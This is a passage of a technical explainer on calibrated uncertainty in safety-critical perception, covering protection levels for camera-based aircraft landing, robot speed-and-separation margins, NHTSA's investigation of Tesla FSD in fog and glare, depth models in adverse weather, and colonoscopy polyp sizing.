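The corners can be wrong and still pass the residual test. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates a protection level, another concept from satellite navigation. This is a bound on the position error that allows for a fault the test has missed. The probability of an undetected error beyond the bound must stay below a set limit, the integrity risk, which is 10⁻⁵ in the paper's simulations.

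The aircraft's systems compare the protection level with an alert limit, the largest tolerable error for the operation. If the protection level is below the alert limit, the aircraft can use the camera's position estimate. Otherwise, the system reports that it is unavailable and the aircraft relies on other instruments. The protection level changes with the view of the runway and the σ of each corner.

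For each direction, the formula is

protection level = g × λ + k × σ_position

The term k × σ_position covers ordinary noise. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues assign it half the integrity risk, which is five in a million. A Gaussian error exceeds 4.6σ with that probability, so k is about 4.6.

The term g × λ allows for the position error caused by a fault that the test misses. λ is the size of fault that the test could still miss too often, on the same scale as the square root of T. g is how many metres the position estimate moves per unit of λ. g depends on which corner is wrong and in which direction, so the software finds the worst direction for each corner and uses the largest g.

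Their settings require a λ of about 7. They allow one false alarm in 100,000, which puts the threshold for T at 23, or 4.8 after taking the square root. They also give each corner a fault probability of 10⁻⁴, so the chance of any fault is about four in 10,000. To keep the risk from missed faults below five in a million, the test can miss at most one fault in 80. Random noise sometimes makes a fault look smaller than it is, so a fault has to be well above 4.8 for the test to catch it that reliably.

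Suppose g is 40 m and σ_position is 15 m. The protection level is then 7 × 40 + 4.6 × 15, or about 350 m. With an alert limit of 300 m, the system would be unavailable even if its position estimate were exactly right.

### The assumed fault rate

Beyer Bruvik and colleagues assumed the fault probability of 10⁻⁴ per point rather than measuring it. Satellite navigation has historical records of how often satellites fail, but there are no equivalent records for networks that find runway corners. Conformal prediction would not need a fault rate, but it would need calibration images that represent the approaches the aircraft will fly.

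The assumption matters most when two corners are wrong at once. The pose has six unknowns and each corner gives two measurements, so at least three of the four corners must be good to determine it. The protection level can therefore allow for only one bad corner, and the calculation relies on it being very rare for two to be bad at once.

If each corner fails independently with probability p, the probability that two fail together is about 6p², because four corners form six pairs. With p = 10⁻⁴, this is 6 × 10⁻⁸. With p = 0.0013, it is about 10⁻⁵, which equals the entire allowed integrity risk, so no protection level, however large, could meet the requirement.

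The assumption that faults at different corners are independent is also doubtful. When the network misplaced the far end of the runway by 184 m, both far corners were wrong for the same reason. The residual test can catch that mistake, but the four-corner protection level treats it as two separate faults that almost never coincide. A realistic fault model would need to include the probability that the network misplaces a whole runway end.

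### How large the bounds are

Beyer Bruvik and colleagues calculated protection levels for a simulated runway 3 km long and 50 m wide, with σ = 1 pixel for every measurement. The table gives the results for an aircraft 2 km from the runway, on a standard approach path that descends at 3°.

| Direction | Attitude estimated from the image | Attitude already known |
|---|---|---|
| Along the track | Over 700 m | Under 140 m |
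| Across the track | 24 to 52 m, as for height | About 2.5 m |
| Height | 24 to 52 m, as for across the track | About 6 m |

The bound along the track is by far the largest. On a 3° path, an aircraft should descend 37 m for every 700 m it advances, so a system with 700 m of uncertainty about distance could misjudge the correct height by tens of metres. An uncertainty of 140 m corresponds to about 7 m of height.

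When the runway is straight ahead, a move along the track and a change in pitch shift the corners in nearly the same way, so the two are easily confused. Other instruments on board can supply the attitude, which helps separate them. It also reduces the unknowns from six to three, leaving five spare measurements for detecting faults instead of two.

The figures for known attitude assume the attitude is exact. With the simulated camera, an error of 0.1° in pitch would shift every corner by about 13 pixels, or 13 times the assumed σ. Any real system would have to include the uncertainty in its attitude sensor and in the camera's mounting angle.

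Using more points on the runway also reduces the bound. With the simulated camera 1 km from the runway and the attitude unknown, the protection level along the track fell from over 400 m with four points to about 32 m with 20 and below 26 m with 30.

Averaging out noise explains only a small part of the improvement from four points to 20. Five times as many points would reduce random error by a factor of about 2.2, but the bound fell by a factor of more than 12. Most of the gain comes from better fault detection, since 20 points supply 40 measurements for the same six unknowns. Going from 20 to 30 points reduces the bound by about as much as averaging alone would.

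The simulation added independent noise to each point. On a real runway, glare or a patch of fog could affect many neighbouring points at once, so 20 points would provide less protection than 20 points with independent noise.

The protection level is also proportional to σ, so if the network's σ needed to be 20% larger, as in the 2025 tests, the 32 m bound would become 38 m. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues say that operational use would require a limit on the network's real fault rate and a check of its calibration.

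### Calibration on real landings

The simulated bounds don't show whether a network's σ is the right size on real approaches. Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* with more than a million real images from Airbus. Cameras on aircraft took the images at several airports, by day and night, from about 6 km away until touchdown.

They started with a trained YOLO-Pose model, a fast network that finds objects and marks points on them in one pass. They left the network unchanged and trained additional layers to predict the uncertainty around each corner, partly because changing the predictions of a network already in use could require a new evaluation or certification. The added layers output two variances and a correlation for each corner, which together describe an ellipse. An ellipse can show that a corner's position is well known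 across the runway but poorly known along it.

The researchers then multiplied the uncertainties by constants fitted to a separate set of images. On the landing images, the predicted ellipses contained close to the intended share of true corners. Calibration was similar whether the runway appeared small or large, which matters because the runway grows in the image throughout the approach.

The same method did less well on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which the points are people's joints. With Gaussian distributions, the actual coverage differed from the intended coverage by an average of 6 percentage points for the smaller of two versions of the network. A distribution with thicker tails reduced the difference to 0.2 points. Klushyn and colleagues kept the Gaussian for landing because the aircraft's navigation filter requires one. They attribute the Gaussian's better fit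 in landing to the runway's fixed shape and the smaller variety of views.

The corner uncertainties were well calibrated in pixels, but Klushyn and colleagues found that the uncertainties in the aircraft's position were less so. They suggest two causes. First, the software uses the fast approximation described above, which becomes inaccurate at long range. In the earlier example, an error of 5 pixels in the runway's width at 6 km makes the distance about 530 m too long or 450 m too short, and a symmetrical σ cannot represent these unequal errors. Second, the software treats the camera's focal length and mounting as exact, so the stated uncertainty leaves out any error in them.

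The most serious failure occurred on a foggy approach to Charlotte Douglas International Airport, in conditions unlike those in the training images. The network failed in several frames, and its predicted uncertainties did not consistently increase. Klushyn and colleagues warn that a navigation filter would give such measurements too much weight. They recommend a separate safeguard, such as a monitor that recognises unfamiliar images or an integrity check on the position.

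The residual test is one such check, and it could reject foggy images in which the corner positions are inconsistent with one another. It would not help if fog shifted all the corners in a consistent way. Klushyn and colleagues did not try the test on the Charlotte images.

### What the European regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules for machine learning. Its March 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed new version that also covers more automated systems, including some that operate with no person present, and took comments until 12 August. In November 2025, EASA also published proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the agency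 planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation.

The safety assessment chapter of EASA's *CoDANN II*, a 2021 report written with the company Daedalean, already included a section on estimating and validating uncertainty.

EASA (2026) summarised its approach for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026. The agency asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain, the conditions in which its makers intend it to work. It suggests that authorities ask whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will detect declining performance or changes in the data after the system enters service. The summary sets no figure for calibration and does not mention predicted uncertainty.

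These questions still apply to a system that uses σ to decide whether its position is safe to use. If the declared domain included fog, the makers would need evidence that the network's σ and the assumed fault rate held in fog. If it excluded fog, the aircraft would need a reliable way to recognise fog. The Charlotte images show that it cannot rely on the network's own σ to do this.

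## A robot keeping its distance from a person

The landing system's protection level changes with each view of the runway. A factory robot can use a simpler method, with a single position for the nearest person and a safety margin that engineers set in advance. If the error in the position never exceeds the margin, the robot needs no other information about uncertainty.

### The separation rule

Under a rule called speed and separation monitoring, an industrial robot slows or stops when a person comes closer than a minimum distance. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* (2023) defines this minimum as the shortest distance at which the robot can still stop before hitting the person. The control software updates the minimum whenever the robot or the person moves.

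The rule appears in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that ISO published in 2016 under the title *Robots and robotic devices*. Since February 2025, the rule has also had its own clause, 5.14.5, in ISO 10218-2, the main standard for robot installations (ISO, *Robotics*, 2025). The machine-safety company IBF Solutions says the new edition incorporates the content of ISO/TS 15066, although ISO (2025) describes the specification as a complement to the standard.

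Bricher and Müller (2025), in their *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* for robot safety, give the formula as

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

where S_p is the minimum separation. The table explains each term, using the example of a robot arm moving straight towards a person at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 s to react, and the arm then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 s.

| Term | Meaning | Distance in the example |
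|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person walks before the robot stops | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s = 0.64 m |
| S_r | Distance the robot travels while the system reacts | 1 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.10 m |
| S_s | Distance the robot travels while braking | 0.5 m/s on average × 0.3 s = 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part can enter the sensor's field before the sensor responds | 0.13 m |
| Z_d | Uncertainty in the person's position | 0.05 m |
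| Z_r | Uncertainty in the robot's position | 0.03 m |
| S_p | Minimum separation | 1.10 m |

If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, ISO/TS 15066 assumes 1.6 m/s at distances above half a metre and 2 m/s below that. For sensors with a flat detection field, C in millimetres is 8 × (d − 14), where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the sensor can detect. The example uses d = 30 mm.

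Sensor uncertainty increases the floor space a robot needs. If an arm can reach 1 m in any direction, it can run at full speed only while people stay outside a circle around it with a radius of 1 m + S_p. In the next table, only Z_d changes.

| Z_d | Minimum separation | Area of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 1.10 m | 13.9 m² |
| 15 cm | 1.20 m | 15.2 m² |
| 40 cm | 1.45 m | 18.9 m² |
| 50 cm | 1.55 m | 20.4 m² |

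Replacing a sensor accurate to 5 cm with one accurate to 40 cm increases the floor area needed for separation by 5 m², or more than a third. If the system took 0.1 s longer to react, the separation would also grow by 26 cm, because the person would walk another 16 cm and the robot would travel another 10 cm.

### Why one position can be enough

The robot's controller only has to check whether the measured distance is greater than S_p. In the example, it begins stopping the robot when the measured distance falls to 1.10 m. If the sensor overestimates the distance by 5 cm, the true distance is 1.05 m, which still covers the other five terms of S_p. A full predictive distribution would improve on this only if it justified a smaller margin.

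A fixed margin also avoids several problems from the earlier cases. It stays the same size when many readings are averaged, whereas σ shrinks even if the readings all share the same error. Engineers can allow for lopsided errors by setting the margin only from errors that place the person too far away, since only those are dangerous. The margin also doesn't require a network to detect its own errors, which the landing network failed to do in fog.

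### Where the margin comes from

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was testing the rule several years before ISO/TS 15066 came out. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring in a Human-robot workspace* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes a system in which laser scanners measured the position and velocity of people and other moving objects. Software combined these measurements with the robot's reported position and velocity, calculated the safe separation, and stopped or restarted the robot.

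Marvel (2013), in *Performance Metrics of Speed and Separation Monitoring in Shared Workspaces*, proposed a way to score such systems. The method draws a bounding region around the robot and another around the obstacle, and takes sensor uncertainty from the observed noise and the radii of the regions. If the regions collide in a test, the score is the percentage of volume that overlaps, so a slight intrusion counts for less than a deep one.

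Engineers cannot set Z_d from noise alone, because readings that agree closely can all share the same offset, as with the misaligned stereo pair. Finding this offset requires comparing the sensor's readings with an independent reference.

IEC TS 62998-1 (IEC, 2019) is a technical specification from the International Electrotechnical Commission for safety sensors that existing product standards do not fully cover. It likewise defines accuracy separately from measurement uncertainty, which is the spread of values. It sets a minimum coverage probability for a sensor's measurements and limits the danger from environmental interference that stops the sensor detecting people at all. Z_d does not account for this loss of detection, although it does allow for position errors.

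Manufacturers also have to state the limits within which a sensor works. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2020) gives the example of a robot that delivers post on a university campus. One of its sensors is a time-of-flight camera, which measures distance from the time light takes to return. The camera's stated range is 4 m, and it responds in 0.05 s. Within that range it can detect objects that measure at least 40 mm in each direction, reflect at least 5% of the light and move no faster than 1.6 m/s.

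The example also assumes that people approach the robot at no more than 0.8 m/s, because signs on the campus forbid running. The robot needs up to 0.7 s to brake from full speed, or 0.75 s including the camera's response time. A person moving at 0.8 m/s covers 0.6 m in that time, and one moving at 1.6 m/s covers 1.2 m. A student who ignores the signs could therefore cover more distance than any reasonable allowance for sensor error.

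IEC's specifications include examples of sensors that output confidence information along with a measurement. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023) adds guidance on providing this information and on algorithms based on training data. IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026; Slovenian for "safety of machinery") is a draft that would turn the 2019 specification into a full international standard. It keeps the requirement for a minimum coverage probability. Voting on the draft closed in May 2026.

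### A camera tested against motion capture

Bricher and Müller measured the terms of the formula for a system that used an Intel RealSense stereo depth camera. A robot arm tightened three screws on an engine block while a person worked beside it. When the person came too close, the arm slowed to between 5 and 20 cm/s, depending on the body part at risk, to keep the force of any contact within the limits in ISO/TS 15066. Since the arm did not have to stop, Bricher and Müller left S_s out of the formula.

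The researchers compared four networks that locate people in the colour image. Software then reads the distance from the matching pixels of the depth image. To establish Z_d, they attached 25 markers to one person and compared the system's positions with a motion-capture system's while the person stood, sat and moved about. To measure the delay, they flashed a light bulb and timed how long the robot took to slow down, using the longest delay from five minutes of tests.

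| Method | Longest delay | Distance walked in that time | Depth uncertainty | Average time for the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the person | 0.37 s | 0.59 m | 0.40 m | 24.8 s |
| Outline of the person | 0.56 s | 0.89 m | 0.33 m | 25.6 s |
| Positions of the joints | 0.31 s | 0.49 m | 0.21 m | 22.8 s |
| Outline of each body part | 0.81 s | 1.30 m | 0.15 m | 22.8 s |
| Laser scanner | – | – | – | 27.0 s |
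| Always at the slow speed | – | – | – | 35.1 s |

Outlining each body part gave the smallest depth uncertainty, but it needed more separation than the other body-part method, locating the joints. Its uncertainty was about 5 cm smaller than the joint method's, but it added 81 cm of walking distance. A faster graphics card would reduce this added distance. The robot finished the job equally fast on average with either method, although its times varied more with the joint method. Bricher and Müller attribute this variation to hidden body parts, which made the joint method less reliable and caused the robot to slow down.

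The uncertainty figures are too small to serve as worst-case limits. Bricher and Müller calculated their upper bounds by adding one standard deviation to the average offset. If the errors are Gaussian, about one reading in six exceeds such a bound. Most of those readings would not lead to a collision, because people rarely walk straight at a robot at 1.6 m/s, so S_h usually includes spare distance. A person who did approach at that speed would not have that margin.

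They also allow little distance for the robot's own motion. They include 5 mm for its travel during the 3 ms it takes to read the joint angles, but nothing for its travel while slowing down. They describe the work as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system.

The joint method also has a weakness at the edges of the body, because it averages depth over a small window around each joint, for example 10 by 10 pixels. At 4 m, this window covers about 85 by 65 mm, roughly the width of a forearm. If a quarter of the window shows a wall 2 m behind the arm, the average places the arm half a metre too far away. Bricher and Müller found comparatively large errors for arms, and this averaging may be one cause.

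### A margin for each distance

A stereo camera's error grows with distance, so a single margin for the whole room would be larger than necessary near the camera. Within 4 m of the camera, the two body-part methods had depth errors of up to about 15 cm. At 6 m, the error for some body parts exceeded 50 cm. Using a 50 cm margin everywhere to account for the errors at 6 m would add 35 cm of unnecessary separation for people within 4 m. In the worked example, this would increase the floor area the robot must avoid from 15.2 to 20.4 m².

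Bricher and Müller based Z_d only on measurements made within 6 m of the camera. Their figures therefore do not apply if a person is close to the robot but more than 6 m from the camera, and they say that installations must avoid this situation.

Engineers could instead test the camera at several distances and store a margin for each. The software would look up the margin for the measured distance, allowing for error in that distance too. This would recover most of the wasted floor space without a learned σ. A learned σ would be more useful for errors that can't be predicted from distance, such as those caused by shiny clothing. But it would have to pass the same kind of verification as the margin it replaced.

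### People the software does not detect

The margin Z_d cannot help when the software misses the person altogether, because there is no measured position to apply it to. Bricher and Müller counted failed detections separately from position errors. The network that draws a box around the person did not find the person in certain poses. The joint method also had difficulty with partly hidden body parts.

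A laser scanner can avoid this kind of failure because it does not have to recognise people. It responds to any large enough object in its field, including a trolley. The camera system can tell a person from a trolley, which lets the robot keep working at full speed when only a trolley is near, but the robot will also keep working at full speed near a worker the system fails to recognise. The robot cannot simply stop whenever the network detects nobody, because it would then also stop whenever the room was empty.

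The robot finished the screwing job about 15% faster with the best camera methods than with the laser scanner. Bricher and Müller attribute the difference to the scanner's large intrusion allowance, C. Using the depth camera to measure the distance to any unexpected object might provide part of that benefit without relying on recognition.

Cameras and scanners can also have their view blocked. Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues (2012), in *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring*, extended NIST's laser-based tracking to monitor hidden areas. One cautious response is to treat the edge of a hidden area as if a person were standing there. With the figures in the worked example, the robot would then have to stop whenever it came within 1.10 m of the space behind a tall pallet. This precaution doesn't protect people in plain view whom the network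 fails to recognise.

Showing that such failures are rare takes many tests. To be 95% confident that a system misses fewer than one person in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 independent trials without a miss. Bricher and Müller collected about 1,000 samples per measurement, but these came from three minutes of watching the same person, so they were far from independent. Their data could not show how the networks would perform with other body shapes, clothing or lighting.

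In a factory, engineers can reduce the number of untested conditions by holding the lighting constant, specifying work clothes and keeping visitors out. They can also stop the robot and repeat the tests when something changes. A fixed margin is safe partly because of these controls, so a margin verified in one factory may be too small in another.

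## Cars that drive by camera in fog and glare

Factory engineers can keep the lighting constant, but a car on a public road can encounter fog or low sun at any time. A car that measures distance by camera therefore needs to detect when its images are too poor to do so reliably. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) can do this. FSD steers and brakes by itself, but the driver must supervise it and take over when necessary.

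### Nine crashes

NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October 2024 after reports of four crashes. Its initial concern was whether FSD could operate safely in reduced visibility, according to *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024). The investigation now focuses on whether FSD can detect that its cameras are impaired and warn the driver in time.

In mid-2021 Tesla began switching its cars from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and added a degradation detection system meant to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver. The number of crashes had risen to nine by the time NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarised the first stage of the investigation. The crashes injured one person and killed another, who was a pedestrian according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

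In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and NHTSA found that in each of those, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek (2026) describes this as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related. It sent Tesla 24 requests for information in July, and in August it extended the deadline for answering eight of them to 23 September (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). By early December there was no public sign of a recall or of a decision to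 close the case.

The nine crashes can't be converted into a crash rate, because nobody has published how far FSD has driven in fog or glare. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage by weather. It also believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The investigation therefore can't yet show whether FSD crashes more often in fog than human drivers do.

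### Tesla's account

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. When NHTSA began the engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency is concerned about both the original system and the updated one.

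Tesla told investors in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon counting", which it said eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Better processing can recover detail that the sensor recorded and ordinary image processing discarded, but not detail from pixels that sunlight has driven to their maximum value. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for test results and a list of the cars that have photon counting.

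In the same letter, NHTSA asks Tesla to explain some of its public statements. A footnote on Tesla's website says that FSD requires active supervision, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla's reasons are not public. The change matters because even an accurate assessment of visibility does little to help a driver who doesn't notice the alert.

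A newer version of the software, FSD V15, began reaching some drivers in November 2026. Tesla claims that it reduces critical driver interventions 25-fold, but Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company gives no baseline. An overall figure also would not show how the software performs in fog.

### What the documents can't show about the software

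A system that doesn't warn of poor visibility fails to communicate uncertainty, but the public documents don't establish that FSD calculates a single distance to each object and ignores the uncertainty. Tesla asked for confidential treatment of parts of its first answers, and a later response has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

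In its July letter, NHTSA asks what "confidence value" triggers each alert and requests the classification thresholds and error counts for two updates, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. These requests suggest that part of the software scores the likelihood that the view is degraded. That score is separate from a predictive distribution for the distance to the car ahead. FSD could have an excellent fog detector while outputting only point estimates of distance, or it could have a good distribution for distance and never use it to trigger an alert.

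The letter also mentions an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. Its contents are not public either. The crashes are evidence that the warnings failed, but we can't tell from them whether a different form of distance output would have prevented the crashes.

### Three depth models in bad weather

Khalefa, Souza and El-Sheimy (2026), in *Evaluation of Metric Monocular Depth Estimation Models Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, tested three published depth models on images from DrivingStereo, with 500 images for each of four kinds of weather. The models were a version of Depth Anything fine-tuned on KITTI; UniDepthV2, a foundation model for metric depth; and PackNet-SfM, which learns from video and uses the car's speed to work out the scale.

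The table gives the average relative error, followed in brackets by the share of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the ground truth.

| Model | Sunny | Cloudy | Foggy | Rainy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything | 23% (25%) | 25% (17%) | 28% (6%) | 31% (6%) |
| PackNet-SfM | 28% (15%) | 30% (13%) | 31% (9%) | 33% (11%) |
| UniDepthV2 | 9% (96%) | 10% (97%) | 10% (97%) | 11% (94%) |

All three models had their largest average errors in rain, but weather was not the main problem for Depth Anything or PackNet-SfM, which already did badly in sunshine. In fog, 94% of Depth Anything's pixels were wrong by at least 20%, yet the average error was only 28%, so most of the errors must have been similar in size, as a mistake in overall scale would make them. The change of camera from KITTI to DrivingStereo is a likely cause. The images for each kind of weather also show different scenes, so the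 differences between columns may not be due to weather alone.

UniDepthV2 did much better, but it had the advantage of training on DrivingStereo, although the paper's abstract describes the tests as zero-shot, meaning on data new to the model. Its small measured error in fog may also be too low. The ground truth comes from a laser scanner, and fog can block laser light, so the average may leave out the pixels most obscured by fog.

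Distance increased UniDepthV2's errors more than weather did. In cloudy conditions, the average error rose from 7.9% within 10 m to 14.5% between 70 and 80 m, or about 11 m in the farther range. Errors also varied between images, averaging 25% in the worst cloudy one.

The study does not show whether any model reported more uncertainty as its depth estimates got worse. UniDepthV2 outputs both a depth and an uncertainty for each pixel, but Khalefa and colleagues evaluated only the depth. In the audit by Deng and colleagues, UniDepthV2 predicted errors far larger than its actual ones. Those predictions could still be useful if they rose in rain or at long range, because a planner could rescale them.

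### A stopped vehicle 40 m ahead

The planner is the part of the software that chooses the car's speed and path. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle. The system takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The distance it needs is

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 8) = 35 m

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. If the camera system reports only that the vehicle is 40 m away, the car appears to have 5 m to spare. The table shows how that changes when the system also states a σ, assuming that the errors are Gaussian and σ is the right size. The last two columns give the highest speed at which the car could still stop, for two levels of accepted risk.

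| Stated distance | Chance that the vehicle is nearer than 35 m | Highest speed for a 0.6% risk | Highest speed for a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ± 2 m | 0.6% | 72 km/h | 74 km/h |
| 40 ± 15 m | 37% | 13 km/h | 44 km/h |

By the time the car is this close, it should brake hard in either case, so stated uncertainty is more useful earlier. If fog raises σ to 15 m for objects 40 m away and the planner receives that figure, it can slow the car before any such object appears.

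At a distance of 40 m, a σ of 15 m corresponds to an average error of 12 m, or 30%, about the same as Depth Anything's error in rain. A σ of 2 m at that distance corresponds to an average error of 4%, half of UniDepthV2's error within 10 m in cloudy weather.

This calculation is reliable only if σ is well calibrated. If the system reports a σ of 2 m but the true value is 4 m, the chance that the vehicle is nearer than 35 m is 11% instead of 0.6%. MonoProb's σ was too small by about a factor of two on KITTI.

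If the vehicle ahead is travelling at the same speed and brakes equally hard, the car needs only the 10 m it covers while reacting. With σ = 15 m, a gap estimated at 40 m has a 2.3% chance of really being shorter than 10 m. Widening the estimated gap to 47.5 m would reduce that chance to 0.6%. These figures assume the system knows the other vehicle's speed, which a camera system may have to work out from changes in its own distance estimates. NHTSA has asked Tesla how accurately FSD measures relative speed in fog, smoke and glare.

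### When there is no distance to be uncertain about

The planner can also hand control back to the driver, but this takes time. A driver who needs 2 s to look up and start braking will travel 40 m at 72 km/h, which is the whole distance to the stopped vehicle. The software therefore has to alert the driver when visibility deteriorates, before an obstacle appears.

In some of the crashes in NHTSA's investigation, FSD never detected the vehicle ahead. The software had no distance estimate for it, and so no σ that could have made the planner more cautious. A robot that fails to recognise a worker has the same problem. A planner also needs an estimate of how far away the cameras can reliably detect a vehicle, so that it can keep the car slow enough to stop within that distance.

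| Reliable detection distance | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 35 m | 72 km/h |
| 20 m | 52 km/h |
| 10 m | 33 km/h |

These figures assume the same reaction time and braking as before, and a stationary obstacle. A fixed speed limit, like the robot's fixed margin, would have to be low enough for the thickest fog, which would make the car far too slow on a clear day.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for FSD's maximum detection distance in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and for a list of any conditions the system can't recognise. The public documents do not show whether FSD adjusts its speed to its maximum detection distance.

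### Braking for nothing

A car can also be too cautious. Braking suddenly when the road ahead is clear can cause a rear-end collision, particularly in fog, where the following driver has less time to react. Drivers may learn to ignore a warning that is usually wrong.

Because poor visibility is rare, even a fairly good detector of it can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose visibility is poor for 100 of every 10,000 minutes of driving. A detector that catches 95 of those minutes but wrongly flags 2% of the clear ones will produce 198 false alarms, so about two thirds of its warnings will be wrong. Raising the threshold might reduce the false alarms to 20 but catch only 70 of the 100 bad minutes. The driver would then get no warning for 30 minutes of poor visibility instead of 5.

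In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA requested details of every change since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, including any rise in missed detections. NHTSA later postponed the deadline for this information to September.

On the day NHTSA sent that letter, it also closed a 2022 inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the agency cited a low demonstrated hazard to drivers. That finding suggests needless braking was not very dangerous in those cars, but it doesn't establish that more frequent or harder braking would be safe in fog.

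A planner can make false alarms less disruptive by matching its response to the uncertainty. Slowing from 72 to 60 km/h adds 100 seconds to a 10 km stretch of road and shortens the stopping distance from 35 to about 26 m. The planner can slow down on fairly weak evidence of fog and save hard braking for when a collision is likely.

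## Measuring a polyp during colonoscopy

Guidelines sort polyps, which are growths on the lining of the colon, by size, so changing an estimate from 9 mm to 10 mm can change the doctor's plan. Doctors often can't make a small adjustment when the estimate is uncertain, as a car's planner can by slowing down a little.

### Two limits in millimetres

Some polyps, called adenomas, can develop into cancer. In 2020, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy recommended that patients with one to four adenomas, all under 10 mm and with only mildly abnormal cells, return to routine screening after removal, or have another colonoscopy after 10 years if there is no screening programme. If even one adenoma is 10 mm or more, the next colonoscopy should be after three years. *Navigating the Terrain of Post‐Polypectomy Surveillance*, a review, compares the European, US, British and Asia-Pacific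 guidelines, which all recommend three years for adenomas of this size.

The removal method also changes at 10 mm. ESGE's *Colorectal polypectomy and endoscopic mucosal resection* (2024) recommends a cold snare, a wire loop that cuts without electric current, for polyps up to 9 mm. For adenomas of 10 to 19 mm without a stalk, it recommends a hot snare, which uses current.

The 5 mm limit matters for a cost-saving policy called "resect and discard", in which doctors throw away polyps of up to 5 mm that look harmless instead of sending them to a pathologist. It does not affect the choice of removal tool, because the cold snare is recommended for polyps on both sides of the limit.

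### A size from a single image

In a single image, a small polyp near the camera can look the same as a larger one farther away, and the colon contains no objects of familiar size to help tell them apart. Some systems add a scale by shining a laser or placing an instrument of known size beside the polyp.

Yii, Toh and colleagues (2025), in *Use of artificial intelligence to measure colorectal polyp size*, designed a model to work without either. One network marks the polyp's pixels, a task called segmentation, and another estimates depth. A final stage combines their outputs into a size in millimetres. The researchers trained the model on four artificial polyps and then on 1,304 images of real ones.

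They tested it on 178 images of 52 other polyps. They determined the reference size by comparing each polyp's length in the image with the width of an open snare around it, which the manufacturer gives as 10 or 15 mm. The table counts images by size group. Precision is the share of the model's answers in a group that matched the snare measurement.

| Model's estimate | Snare: 5 mm or less | Snare: 5 to 10 mm | Snare: 10 mm or more | Precision |
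|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm or less | 80 | 12 | 0 | 87.0% |
| 5 to 10 mm | 5 | 72 | 2 | 91.1% |
| 10 mm or more | 0 | 1 | 6 | 85.7% |

The last figure comes from only seven images. Even if the images were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from 42% to almost 100%. Eight images showed polyps of at least 10 mm, and the model placed two of them below that limit. At least two of the eight showed polyps of about 20 mm, which are easy to place on the correct side of 10 mm.

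Yii and colleagues chose test images with a snare around the polyp because they needed the snare for the reference measurement. If the model worked from those same images, it could have used the snare to judge the polyp's size, and its accuracy without one would remain unknown.

### What limits of agreement describe

On average, the model's sizes and the snare's differed by −0.03 mm, so neither method was consistently larger. The limits of agreement show how far apart the two methods were on individual images:

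limits of agreement = mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

If the differences are Gaussian, about 95% of them fall between these limits. Yii and colleagues obtained limits of −1.65 mm and 1.60 mm. Half the distance between them is 1.625 mm, and dividing that by 1.96 gives a standard deviation of 0.83 mm.

Six of the 178 differences (3.4%) fell outside the limits, close to the expected 5%. But the largest was 3.47 mm. If the differences followed a Gaussian with this standard deviation, one that large would occur only about once in 35,000 images, so large errors are more common than you would expect from the limits.

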